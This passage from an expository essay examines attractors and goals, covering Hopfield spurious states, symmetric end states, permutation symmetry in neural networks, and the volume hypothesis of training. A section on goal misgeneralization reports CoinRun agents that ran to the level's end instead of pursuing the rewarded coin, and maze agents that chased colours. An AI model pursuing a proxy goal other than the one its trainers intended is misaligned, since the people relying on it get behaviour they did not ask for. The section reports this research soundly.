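As the training set grew, memorised outputs became rarer and generalised ones more common. Spurious outputs peaked at intermediate sizes, and Pham and colleagues regard them as the first sign that a model can create something new. But most new images from a well-trained model are generalised outputs, which have no separate valleys. On the ring, every arc attracts a wedge of starting points and contains shorter arcs that do the same, so in Milnor's terms the ring has no minimal attractor. It is more accurate to say that this system ends up somewhere on the ring than to list its end states.

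The boundary between the types depends partly on the method. A spurious output that appeared only once would count as generalised, and around the peak, generating twice as many outputs revealed more spurious ones. Pham and colleagues also found larger basins for memorised and spurious outputs than for generalised ones, but they calculated each volume as if the basin were a ball, an assumption that failed badly for Zhang and Strogatz's rings of oscillators. For Stable Diffusion, a large commercial-scale image model, they examined only a few hand-picked examples. Pham adds in a thesis that spurious states mark the onset of generalisation, but does not prove that they cause it.

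They also found that during the transition, in models trained on a set of small photographs, spurious outputs had the lowest energy of the three types. This resembles the result for spin-glass states, in that the deepest valleys were again not those of the training data.

Spurious states are not always welcome. One of their examples is an aeroplane with a large wing that does not appear in the training pictures. Another is a shirt with one sleeve, produced by a model trained on pictures of shirts with two sleeves or none. Both are new and stable, but someone who wants pictures of wearable shirts would call the one-sleeved shirt a mistake.

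Pham's experiments with text have a clearer standard. He trained diffusion models on growing collections of sentences, replaced some of the words with random ones, and measured how many the model restored. As the collection grew, the models restored fewer words in training sentences and more in unseen ones, until the two rates were about equal. He calls the basins around training sentences and unseen sentences "objects of the same kind". An attractor at an unseen sentence is spurious if the device is meant to store the training set, but it is a success if the device is meant to restore sentences like that one.

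### What makes a state unintended

*Learning About Learning* calls the stored states "intended" and the spurious ones "unintended minima". In the eight-unit network, someone who had only the finished weights could guess which were which, because the stored patterns have lower energy. But this isn't always possible. Storing a fourth pattern, (− − + + + + + +), alongside P, Q and R changes the weights between units 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 to ½, and all the others to 0. Any state in which the two units in each pair agree is then stable. There are 16 such states, all with energy −2.

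Now erase the network and store four different patterns:

- (+ + + + + + + +)
- (− − − − + + + +)
- (− − + + − − + +)
- (− − + + + + − −)

Both networks end up with the same weights. In the first, P is a memory and all-plus is spurious, and in the second the reverse is true. Because the weights are identical, no test of the finished networks can show which state was stored. Whether a state is stored or spurious depends on how the weights were produced, just as the error in the toggle switch that flipped overnight depended on the switch's past.

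A state can also be wanted without having been stored. In Hopfield's version with units of 0 and 1, the state with every unit off is always stable, although nobody stores it. Normally the network rarely ends there, but raising the threshold at which units switch on makes it a likely result for cues that resemble no memory. Hopfield interprets this result as recognition that the cue is unfamiliar, and a designer who raises the threshold for that reason intends it. Conversely, someone who stores a misspelt name has stored a state they don't want.

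Which stable state counts as the goal also depends on what the network is used for. *Hopfield Networks in Non-volatile Memory* (2026) describes how the same kind of network can search for solutions to problems such as the travelling salesman's, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The designer stores no trips, but chooses the weights so that shorter trips have lower energy. The lowest-energy state is therefore the goal, and a stable state with higher energy is a failure or, at best, a compromise. In a memory with a load of 0.1, by contrast, choosing the lowest-energy state would give a spin-glass state instead of a stored one.

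### The goal as a map from cue to memory

Even in a memory without spurious states, it would be odd to call P the goal, because ending at P is right if the cue was a damaged P and wrong if it was a damaged Q. *Beyond the Maximum Storage Capacity Limit in Hopfield Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the network as a system that connects each input to an output. On this view, the network's one purpose is to carry out a map g from each cue c to the pattern g(c) that the network should return. A run from c succeeds if it ends at g(c).

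This differs from all the earlier readings. On the disjunctive reading, a network that answered every cue with "Harold, grey" would be perfect, since it would always end at a stored memory. On the several-goals reading, the goal is whichever attractor the cue's basin leads to, so the network succeeds even when damage has moved the cue into the wrong basin. Under the map, both are failures. In Hopfield's simulations, the network reached the nearest memory only about 20% of the time when the cue differed from it in 12 of the 30 units, so most of those runs were errors under the map, wherever they ended.

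The purpose of the toggle switch is also a map of this kind, with the last pulse as the cue.

The map g from starting states to correct end states must come from somewhere other than the network. The basins of any system that settles predictably already define a map from starts to ends. If g were simply that map, no run could ever fail, and the goal would rule nothing out, like a disjunction of everything that happens. For a memory, g might give the stored pattern that differs from the cue in the fewest units. For a receiver on a noisy line, it might give the message that the sender meant, which can be a different pattern if the noise was severe. Some cues may have more than one right answer. A cue halfway between two memories could reasonably lead to either, so the goal for that cue is the disjunction of the two.

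The view works less well for a diffusion model that starts from pure noise, because no particular image is the right answer to a particular sample of noise. A model that returned the same excellent picture of a church from every sample would never produce a bad image, but it would be useless as a generator. Users want the pictures to vary about as much as real churches do, and only a set of runs can have that property, not a single end state.

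## Mirror-image end states: when equivalent attractors form a single goal

Some attractors are mirror images of each other. A ruler balanced on its end will fall to the left or to the right. *Observing the Symmetry of Attractors*, by Schenker and Swift, uses it as an example of a symmetric system whose attractors are not themselves symmetric. One could say that the ruler has a single end state, lying flat, and that the side doesn't matter. By the same argument, the attractors −1 and +1 of dx/dt = x − x³ would count as one goal.

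### The reduced description

A *symmetry* of a dynamical system is a transformation of its states that leaves the rule of motion unchanged. ChaosBook's *Flips, slides and turns* gives the test f(gx) = g f(x), where f is the rule and g the transformation. Transforming a state before it moves must give the same result as transforming it afterwards. The reflection x → −x passes this test for f(x) = x − x³, because f(−x) = −x + x³ = −f(x), so the mirror image of every trajectory is also a trajectory.

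According to Schenker and Swift, a symmetry turns an attractor either into itself or into another attractor that doesn't overlap it. This holds for attractors that draw in every nearby starting point, so attractors with intermingled basins, which Schultz and colleagues studied, can be exceptions. Reflection swaps the attractors −1 and +1, while a rotation turns Milnor's attracting circle into itself. An attractor and all its images form a family of *symmetry-related attractors*.

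The *reduced description* treats a state and its images as one state. Under reflection, x and −x have the same size r = |x|, and r obeys

dr/dt = r − r³, with r ≥ 0.

The reduced description, which tracks only r = |x|, has one attractor, at r = 1. In the full description, a push that takes x from +1 to −0.1 sends the system to the other attractor, at x = −1. In the reduced description, the same push lowers r from 1 to 0.1, and r then climbs back to 1.

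The reduction works because the speed of r depends only on r. With the constant h = 0.2 added to the equation, r rises at speed 0.2 when x = 1 and falls at the same speed when x = −1, so knowing only that r = 1 is no longer enough to predict what r will do next. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves a general version that also covers systems with randomness. If the next state depends only on the present one and the rule has the symmetry, the reduced state predicts its own future as well as the full state would.

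The ring of clocks has a symmetry with infinitely many images. Its rule depends only on the angles between hands, so turning all the hands together leaves the rule unchanged. "All hands pointing the same way" is therefore a circle of states, one for each direction. A push can leave the ring pointing in a new direction, so the attractor is the whole circle rather than any single direction. *Orbital stability* (2014) uses the term *relative equilibrium* for a state that is at rest in the reduced description. Each such circle was already counted as one attractor in the earlier total of 41 for 83 clocks. Reversing the sign of every angle is another symmetry, which pairs each winding number q with −q and lowers the count to 21.

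### What symmetry guarantees

Differentiating both sides of f(−x) = −f(x) gives f′(−x) = f′(x), so the system returns to −1 at the same rate as to +1. The rates also match far from the attractors, because trajectories that start as mirror images remain mirror images. For example, recovery from 1.8 to +1 takes exactly as long as recovery from −1.8 to −1.

Symmetry also makes the two basins mirror images, but they contain equal shares of the starting states only if those states are also distributed symmetrically.

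A small bias in the rule removes both guarantees.

| | h = 0 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable states | −1 and +1 | −0.88 and 1.09 |
| Return rates | 2 and 2 | 1.32 and 2.55 |
| Shares of starts from −2 to 2 | 50% and 50% | 45% and 55% |

Few real objects are perfectly symmetric. A ruler has some slight bend or lean, so its two ways of falling are only approximately equivalent.

### Testing the idea that they are one goal

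A simple principle would be that symmetry-related attractors always form a single goal. This has some advantages over the earlier proposals. The example of Fodor's frog showed that a disjunctive goal needs a reason for each state it includes, and symmetry seems to supply one, because nothing in the dynamics favours either state. The principle also keeps some attractors separate, since in the ring of clocks it combines winding numbers 1 and −1 but keeps both apart from 0. It also agrees with the earlier scores in bits. If r ranges from 0 to 2 and the target runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the target fills 10% of the range and scores 3.3 bits, the same as "A or B".

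A pendulum that can go over the top is an easy case. If its recorded angle does not reset after each turn, it can come to rest at 0 degrees, 360 degrees, 720 degrees and so on. Adding a full turn is a symmetry of its motion, and the reduced description is the direction in which the pendulum hangs. Nobody would say that a pendulum at 360 degrees had missed its goal of 0. But this is a weak test, because both angles describe the same position. If each turn wound a cable around the axle, the two angles would describe different positions, and too many turns would break the cable.

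#### Driving on the left or the right

Suppose a share p of drivers keeps to the right and the rest keep to the left. A driver does well when the oncoming driver follows the same rule, which happens with probability p for those who keep right and 1 − p for the others. If drivers gradually copy whoever does better, the standard equation for such copying is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Writing x = 2p − 1 turns this into dx/dt = ½(x − x³), which is the familiar equation at half speed. Its attractors are "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right", and the equation is symmetric, so swapping left and right leaves it unchanged.

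On an island without cars or neighbours, traffic could keep to the left or the right equally well, so the goal is for everyone to use the same side. The two sides are no longer equivalent once there are cars with the steering wheel on one side, junctions built for one direction and a land border. Sweden switched from left to right in 1967, when its neighbours already drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the wheel on the left.

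Even on the island, a single driver cannot treat the two sides as interchangeable, because the driver has to use the side that others use. Researchers who train artificial agents to cooperate face the same problem. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) illustrates it with two strangers who each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine are related by symmetry, and any of them is ideal for two players who have agreed on it. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average. They do better with the tenth lever, which gets them 0.9 points every time because both can single it out as the only one of its kind.

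The paper's algorithm trains agents to avoid arbitrary choices between equivalent options. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained this way fail with partners who already follow a convention. Similarly, a newcomer to a country needs to learn which side of the road people already drive on.

#### Reversed organs

Roughly one person in 10,000 has situs inversus, a mirror-image arrangement of the organs in the chest and abdomen. Most of these people are healthy, so either arrangement seems to work. But severe heart defects are common when only some organs are reversed, so the organs have to match one another in orientation.

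Development normally favors one arrangement, since almost everyone has the heart on the left. In the early embryo, tiny moving hairs called cilia help determine which side it forms on. Among people born with cilia that don't work properly, about half have reversed organs, as expected if the two arrangements are equal basins and the bias is gone. The arrangements are still not interchangeable, because a surgeon who transplants a heart from an ordinary donor into someone with reversed organs has to reroute the large blood vessels.

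We can reasonably say that the embryo's goal is a consistent arrangement of organs, whichever side the heart is on. A supporter of the selection-history view could object that only the ordinary arrangement has a long record of success among our ancestors.

#### A pattern and its reverse

Reversing every unit in a Hopfield network is a symmetry, so each stored pattern in the eight-unit example had a stable reverse. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives an example with four units and one stored pattern, (+ − − +). The network goes to the reverse pattern, (− + + −), if it starts from (− + − −), which has only one sign right. It reaches the stored pattern only if more than half of the starting signs are correct.

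By the simple principle, the stored pattern and its reverse are one goal, but a user usually needs the stored pattern. Computers commonly store the letter W as 01010111. Flipping every bit gives 10101000, which doesn't stand for any letter in ASCII. If the units are the pixels of a black-and-white picture, the reverse is a photographic negative, which may be good enough for recognising a digit but not for printing it.

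For other uses of such a network, the reversed state is just as good. *Reducing hyperparameter sensitivity in measurement-feedback based Ising machines* (Sevenants, Van der Sande and Verschaffelt, 2026) describes the *maximum cut* problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the greatest total weight. The sign of each unit shows which group its point belongs to. Suppose four guests must sit at two tables, and guest 1 has quarrelled with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. The states (+ − + −) and (− + − +) differ in every unit, but they describe the same division of the guests, which separates every quarrelling pair.

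*Genuine Multipartite Entanglement in Quantum Optimization* (2024), a study of quantum methods for this problem, adds a small term to the energy that favours one of the two solutions. This makes the measurements easier to interpret, and nothing is lost because both solutions give the same cut. In a memory, however, a term that favoured the reversed patterns would ruin recall.

### Interchangeable for what comes next

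These cases suggest a better criterion. Symmetry-related attractors form a single goal if they are also interchangeable for whatever uses or depends on the end state. The letter W and its reverse don't meet this condition. The two seating plans do if the tables are alike, but not if one table is next to the kitchen and a guest has asked to sit there.

The second condition also helps to decide how many states to merge, which symmetry alone leaves open. Rosas trained Hopfield networks of 20 by 20 units on the letters G, J and R in all eight orientations that quarter turns and reflections can produce. One reduced description keeps only the letter, while another also keeps whether it is mirrored, but not how far it is turned. Descriptions based on symmetry predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. This supports the theorem but doesn't single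 out one level of description as the goal. Someone sorting loose plastic letters could ignore turns and reflections, but a sign painter can't, and in Russian a mirrored R is a different letter.

An objection is that "downstream" has no natural limit. Any two different states have different effects somewhere, if only because the ruler knocks over a cup on the left and not on the right. If every effect counts, no two attractors are interchangeable. We could count only the effects that gave us a reason to speak of a goal, such as keeping quarrelling guests apart, but then we would need to know the purpose before applying the criterion. A marble on an uninhabited planet might come to rest in either of two identical hollows. Nothing depends on which one, so the hollows are trivially interchangeable, and the criterion would give the marble a single goal when it may have none. The criterion can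 therefore help us decide whether to add "or" to a goal that we already have grounds to attribute, but it can't supply those grounds.

A disjunctive goal also does not require symmetry. A tray with one deep hollow and one shallow one keeps a marble off the floor in either hollow, though the hollows differ in return rate and basin of attraction. Symmetry guarantees that the system recovers equally well at each end state.

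### Swapping the hidden units of a neural network

Artificial neural networks have enormous families of symmetry-related end states. Take a small network with one hidden layer, the layer of units between input and output. For an input x, its output is

y = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼx),

where wⱼ and vⱼ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit j, and σ is a fixed function. Swapping two units together with their weights only changes the order of the terms, so y stays the same for every x. If all n units are different, there are n! = 1 × 2 × … × n orders, and therefore n! settings of the weights that compute the same function. With three hidden layers of 512 units, the number is about 10³⁵⁰⁰. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image-recognition network.

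Training a neural network is a dynamical system whose state is the list of weights. Each step changes the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's error. If we swap two units in a layer at the start and use the same data in the same order, the run is the same except for the swap. The starting weights are usually random and drawn in the same way for all units in a layer, so every ordering of the units is equally likely. These orderings all give the same outputs, so they count as one goal for anyone who uses only the outputs.

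Swapping the two hidden units of a network doesn't change the function it computes, but the original and the swapped copy are not interchangeable for someone who wants to average their weights. Suppose the network's output is the sum of vσ(wx) over its two units, where σ(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If one unit has w = 1 and v = 3, and the other has w = 2 and v = −2, both networks output 3x − 4x = −x for positive x. Averaging their weights gives both units w = 1.5 and v = 0.5, and the output becomes 1.5x.

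#### Aligning separately trained networks

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of the separation between solutions that ordinary training finds comes from the order of their hidden units. They proposed that if one network's units are suitably reordered, the loss stays low all along the straight line between its weights and those of another, separately trained network. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its ends, so the conjecture predicts a barrier of about zero.

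Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three methods of reordering. One works a layer at a time, putting network B's units in the order that makes its weights most similar to network A's, and repeats this until nothing changes. It takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no training data.

| Networks | Barrier after reordering |
|---|---|
| Trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) | Zero |
| ResNet20 of ordinary width, trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Above zero |
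| Much wider ResNet20, same photographs | Zero |
| Trained on a large photograph collection (ImageNet) | 67% lower than without reordering, but above zero |
| Simple networks early in training | Above zero |

They concluded that the landscape often contains nearly a single basin once one allows for reordering. They also constructed a pair of low-loss solutions that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training did not produce that pair, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that the result depends on training as well as network design. The failures in the table don't refute the conjecture either, because the search may have missed a better order. Networks of realistic width have far too many orders to check, which makes the conjecture almost impossible to disprove.

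Later work has narrowed the claim. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that such connections improve with width and get worse with depth. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a flaw in the original procedure for merging more than two networks. The procedure aligns each network with the average of the others, but that average may not lie in any low-loss basin. Merging networks in pairs avoids this problem but takes more computation.

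Reordering units is also too limited for Transformers, the design behind current language models. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used a broader class of symmetries and found paths with low or zero barriers between separately trained image Transformers, and between separately trained copies of the language model GPT-2. Two networks can therefore seem to lie in separate basins because the researcher has left out a symmetry.

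Width may explain part of the earlier success. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that previous work needed a ResNet20 with 32 times the usual width to get a good connection after reordering. They found that widening alone makes a low-loss straight line between two networks much more likely. If so, a low barrier between two wide networks is weaker evidence that reordering removed the only important difference between them.

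A low barrier also doesn't make two networks copies of each other. Swapping hidden units preserves a network's output for every input, but two separately trained networks may have equally low loss and still answer the same question differently.

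## Trained networks: which solution training reaches

A trained neural network has two state spaces. Training moves it through the space of its possible weights. When the network runs after training, the weights stay fixed and the state is the list of *activations*, the current values of its units. For example, a Hopfield network recalls a pattern by changing its activations, while reordering a network's hidden units gives a different point in weight space.

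The point in weight space where training ends determines how the network's activations respond to every input, and so what the network will do, even in situations that never came up in training. That point is not itself a goal of the network. A trained chess program, for example, may aim to win games without aiming to have particular weights.

### Eight stable states for one task

In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a study of attractors among the activations of trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. One of their networks had to remember three bits. It had three inputs, which occasionally received a short positive or negative pulse, and three outputs. Each output had to show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The trained network had eight stable states, one for each combination of the three signs. Sussillo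 and Barak found these states by searching for activations that did not change over time. They also found unstable rest points, which lie between the stable states and shape the network's route from one to another when a pulse arrives.

Three copies of the familiar equation can do the same task:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ − xᵢ³ + uᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3,

where uᵢ is the pulse on input i and is zero most of the time. Without pulses, each xᵢ can rest at −1, 0 or +1, which gives 27 rest points. The eight without a zero are stable. A pulse of strength 2 that lasts one unit of time carries xᵢ from −1 across the boundary at 0, after which it settles at +1. If xᵢ is already at +1, the same pulse pushes it higher for a moment and it comes back.

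As with the toggle switch, the goal is a map, here from the history of pulses to the correct state, so a single goal can require several attractors.

### Training a network with two weights

Attractors in weight space raise a different problem, because training may be unable to tell two solutions apart. Suppose a tiny network has to judge positions in a video game. Its input x₁ is 1 if the position contains a coin, x₂ is 1 if it is at the right-hand end of the level, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the correct output there is 1. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and moving downhill on it gives

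dw₁/dt = dw₂/dt = 1 − w₁ − w₂.

Both weights change at the same speed, so the difference between them never changes. Training ends wherever the sum reaches 1.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for coin at the end | Output for coin alone | Output for end alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| −0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

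All three networks fit the training data perfectly. The first assigns a higher value to the coin than to the end of the level, and the second does the opposite, but the difference would go unnoticed until someone moved the coin. In Milnor's terms, the whole line of solutions is an attractor, but no single point on it is, because training from a random start has zero probability of reaching exactly that point.

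Now suppose the coin and the end appear separately in 2% of the training examples. Half of these show a coin elsewhere, with correct output 1, and half show the end without a coin, with correct output 0. Only the weights (1, 0) now have zero loss. The sum of the weights still approaches 1 at a rate of about 2, but their difference approaches its correct value at a rate of 0.01. After 100 units of time, w₁ is 0.89 in the first network and 0.74 in the second. After 500 units, both values are above 0.99.

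### Equal scores and different rules

Real networks also reach solutions whose behavior differs only on unusual inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) *fine-tuned* BERT, an early language model, which means they trained the already trained model further for a particular task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times, starting from the same pretrained weights and using the same examples. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small added output layer and in the order of the examples, both set by a *random seed*.

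On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. By this rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Runs that scored near zero applied the shortcut almost every time, and even the best run had not fully learned to tell subjects from objects.

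McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) took the five of these models that relied least on the shortcut and the five that relied on it most, and measured the loss along straight lines between their weights. The loss stayed low between models with the same strategy, but there were barriers of higher loss between the two groups. These barriers appeared on ordinary examples, on which both groups do well.

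Juneja and colleagues sorted all the models into two clusters based on the barriers between models. Models in the larger cluster tended to use the grammatical structure of a sentence, while those in the smaller one treated it more like an unordered set of words. They found similar clusters for a task about whether two questions mean the same thing. Cluster membership predicted a model's strategy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. They also used the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to look for a reordering of the units that would remove the barriers. They found none, though the search may have missed one.

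They call each cluster's region a basin but define it by low loss along straight lines, not by where training would go from each starting point. They also have some evidence of basins in the usual sense. When they trained the question models for longer, models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, while models well inside either cluster moved closer to its centre. More training would therefore not have turned every shortcut model into one that used grammar.

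### The agent that ran past the coin

It is debatable whether a fine-tuned BERT, which gives answers, has a goal. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, is a clearer case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level of obstacles and enemies. Touching the coin was the only source of reward, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

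Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. To distinguish this from incompetence, they use a method by Orseau and colleagues that calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for a program that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

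The runner would get some coins just because they lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) checked for this in a repeat of the experiment and reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% success rate could look like evidence of a partial interest in coins.

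"The end of the level" is also an imprecise description of the agent's goal. The training method of Langosco and colleagues uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic valued being at the wall. In ordinary levels both lead to the same place, so even one training run can leave more than one candidate for the goal.

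More varied training corrected the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the levels later collected coins anywhere. A few examples that separate the coin from the end were also enough to leave a single solution in the two-weight network.

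#### When the seed decides the goal

Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several random seeds. They also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went to the gem, so they seemed to respond more to colour than to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Computer images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others the gem. On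 a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents that learned to use the green channel follow anything green, whether a gem or a line. A regression supports this, although an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem. "Colour" and "shape" are therefore poor names for what these agents pursue. Agents trained with different seeds also behaved consistently in the original maze partly because the test used a red line. A green line would have shown differences between them.

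Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Seeds in newer models

These experiments used small models, and most are several years old. Training whole language models many times is expensive, but *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the five existing ones in a family of language models, so that each of five sizes had ten seeds. Training went similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

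*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word-by-word predictions of models trained with different random seeds. The predictions were similar at first, became more similar, then diverged sharply and, except in the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. Predictions converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones. If the trend with model size continued, large models would depend less on their seeds, at least for ordinary text.

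However, earlier experiments also found agreement on ordinary text. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) shows the same pattern in a newer kind of model, a language model adapted to recognise speech. Word error rates across six seeds varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. A seed's result on the first set did not predict its result on the second. With a larger model and three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. All runs started from the same weights, so the differences arose during training. Further runs without *dropout*, the random switching-off of units during training, suggested that the order of the data was the main cause. Small random differences in how the hardware adds up numbers could also have contributed.

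### The volume hypothesis

The *volume hypothesis* tries to explain why training reaches some of the solutions that fit the training data more often than others. It proposes that training mostly finds the kinds of solution that take up the most weight space. On this view, picking weights at random until some fit the data would give similar results to ordinary training, though it would take too long to be practical.

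In the two-weight network, training and random guessing produce exactly the same spread of solutions if the starting weights come from independent bell curves of equal width centred on 0. The sum and difference of the weights are then statistically independent. Random guessing keeps only the weights whose sum is close to 1, which doesn't affect the distribution of the difference. Training moves the sum to 1 and leaves the difference unchanged. But if training always began at (0, 0), it would always end at (0.5, 0.5), while random guessing would still produce the whole spread.

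#### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea on networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to reduce a network's loss, using a few random examples at a time. The team trained a network on 10,000 digits from a million different starts and each time recorded its answers on 100 other digits. Two networks with the same 100 answers counted as the same function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers.

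A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each function. This probability was usually within a factor of ten of the probability that training would produce the same function, although an average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. Functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the training runs. The mean error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random weights that fit the training data.

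Mingard and colleagues describe the probability that training reaches a function as a measure of the function's basin of attraction, which makes it a basin stability for random starting weights. The random-weight probability measures the volume of weights that already compute the function. A solution could occupy little volume and still attract starts from far away, so the agreement between the two probabilities is informative. One weakness is that they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, instead of sampling random networks that fit the data.

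#### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region in weight space around a trained network where its predictions stay nearly the same. They pick many random directions from the trained weights and, along each one, find the distance r at which the predictions have changed by a small fixed amount. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over directions.

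This average is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the longest distances, and a random sample of directions will usually miss those. With 1,000 weights, a distance 1% longer contributes about 21,000 times as much. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often from directions in which they expect the predictions to change slowly, then correct for the uneven sampling. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in the measured region with a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000.

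The main comparison used two image classifiers. One was trained normally. The other was also penalised for doing well on a separate set of pictures, which made it generalise badly while still fitting its training data. The badly generalising network ended with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger volume for much of the training, until it began to overfit around step 30,000.

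Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also measure in each direction only as far as the first point where the predictions change too much. For the rings of oscillators, nearly all of a basin lay beyond the first point where a line left it, so a region measured this way may be a poor guide to where training will go. They suggest that a better test would measure the set of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour.

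#### Evidence against it

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with opposite results. Peleg and Hein guessed weights at random until a network fit its training data, and found that such networks generalised worse than trained ones. But guessing is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used much more data and a method from physics, and their results mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

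Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. To make the count feasible, they allowed each weight only two values. Their program changes a few weights at a time and favors accuracy levels it has visited less often, which makes the estimate possible. Across three network designs and two image datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. That could reconcile the earlier results, although 600 examples is very few by current standards.

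The network's design also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove for simple cases that random guessing generalises worse as a network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Volume therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of what training finds. Although *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) broadly favours the volume hypothesis, it also states that gradient descent has its own biases.

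The solution with the largest volume need not be the intended one. Simpler functions tend to have larger volumes, and "move right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin and go to it". If it is simpler, the hypothesis would explain why the CoinRun agents reliably learned the wrong goal.

### Are the solutions really separate?

Juneja and colleagues note that earlier work by Draxler, Garipov and others found curved paths of nearly constant loss that generally connect trained networks, even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. The solutions are therefore generally not the separate valleys that the terms "volume" and "basin" suggest.

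A network with output (a² + b²)x shows how this can happen. If the correct output is x, every point on the circle a² + b² = 1 is a perfect solution. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through (0, 0), where the network always outputs zero and the loss is high. Following the circle between the same two points keeps the loss at zero. The networks at both points compute the same function, despite the barrier on the straight line between them. In the first two-weight network, solutions that respond differently to the coin lie on one straight line with no barrier between them. So the presence or absence of a barrier doesn't show whether two networks behave alike.

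If low-loss solutions form one connected region, it is misleading to ask which of several separate attractors a run reached. But training won't necessarily follow a path that connects two solutions, and for predicting behaviour, whether it would is more important than whether the path exists. When the loss is at its minimum everywhere on the circle, nothing pushes the weights around it. The clusters that Juneja and colleagues found also kept their central members through further training, although a curved path between clusters may well exist.

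### High and low path dependence

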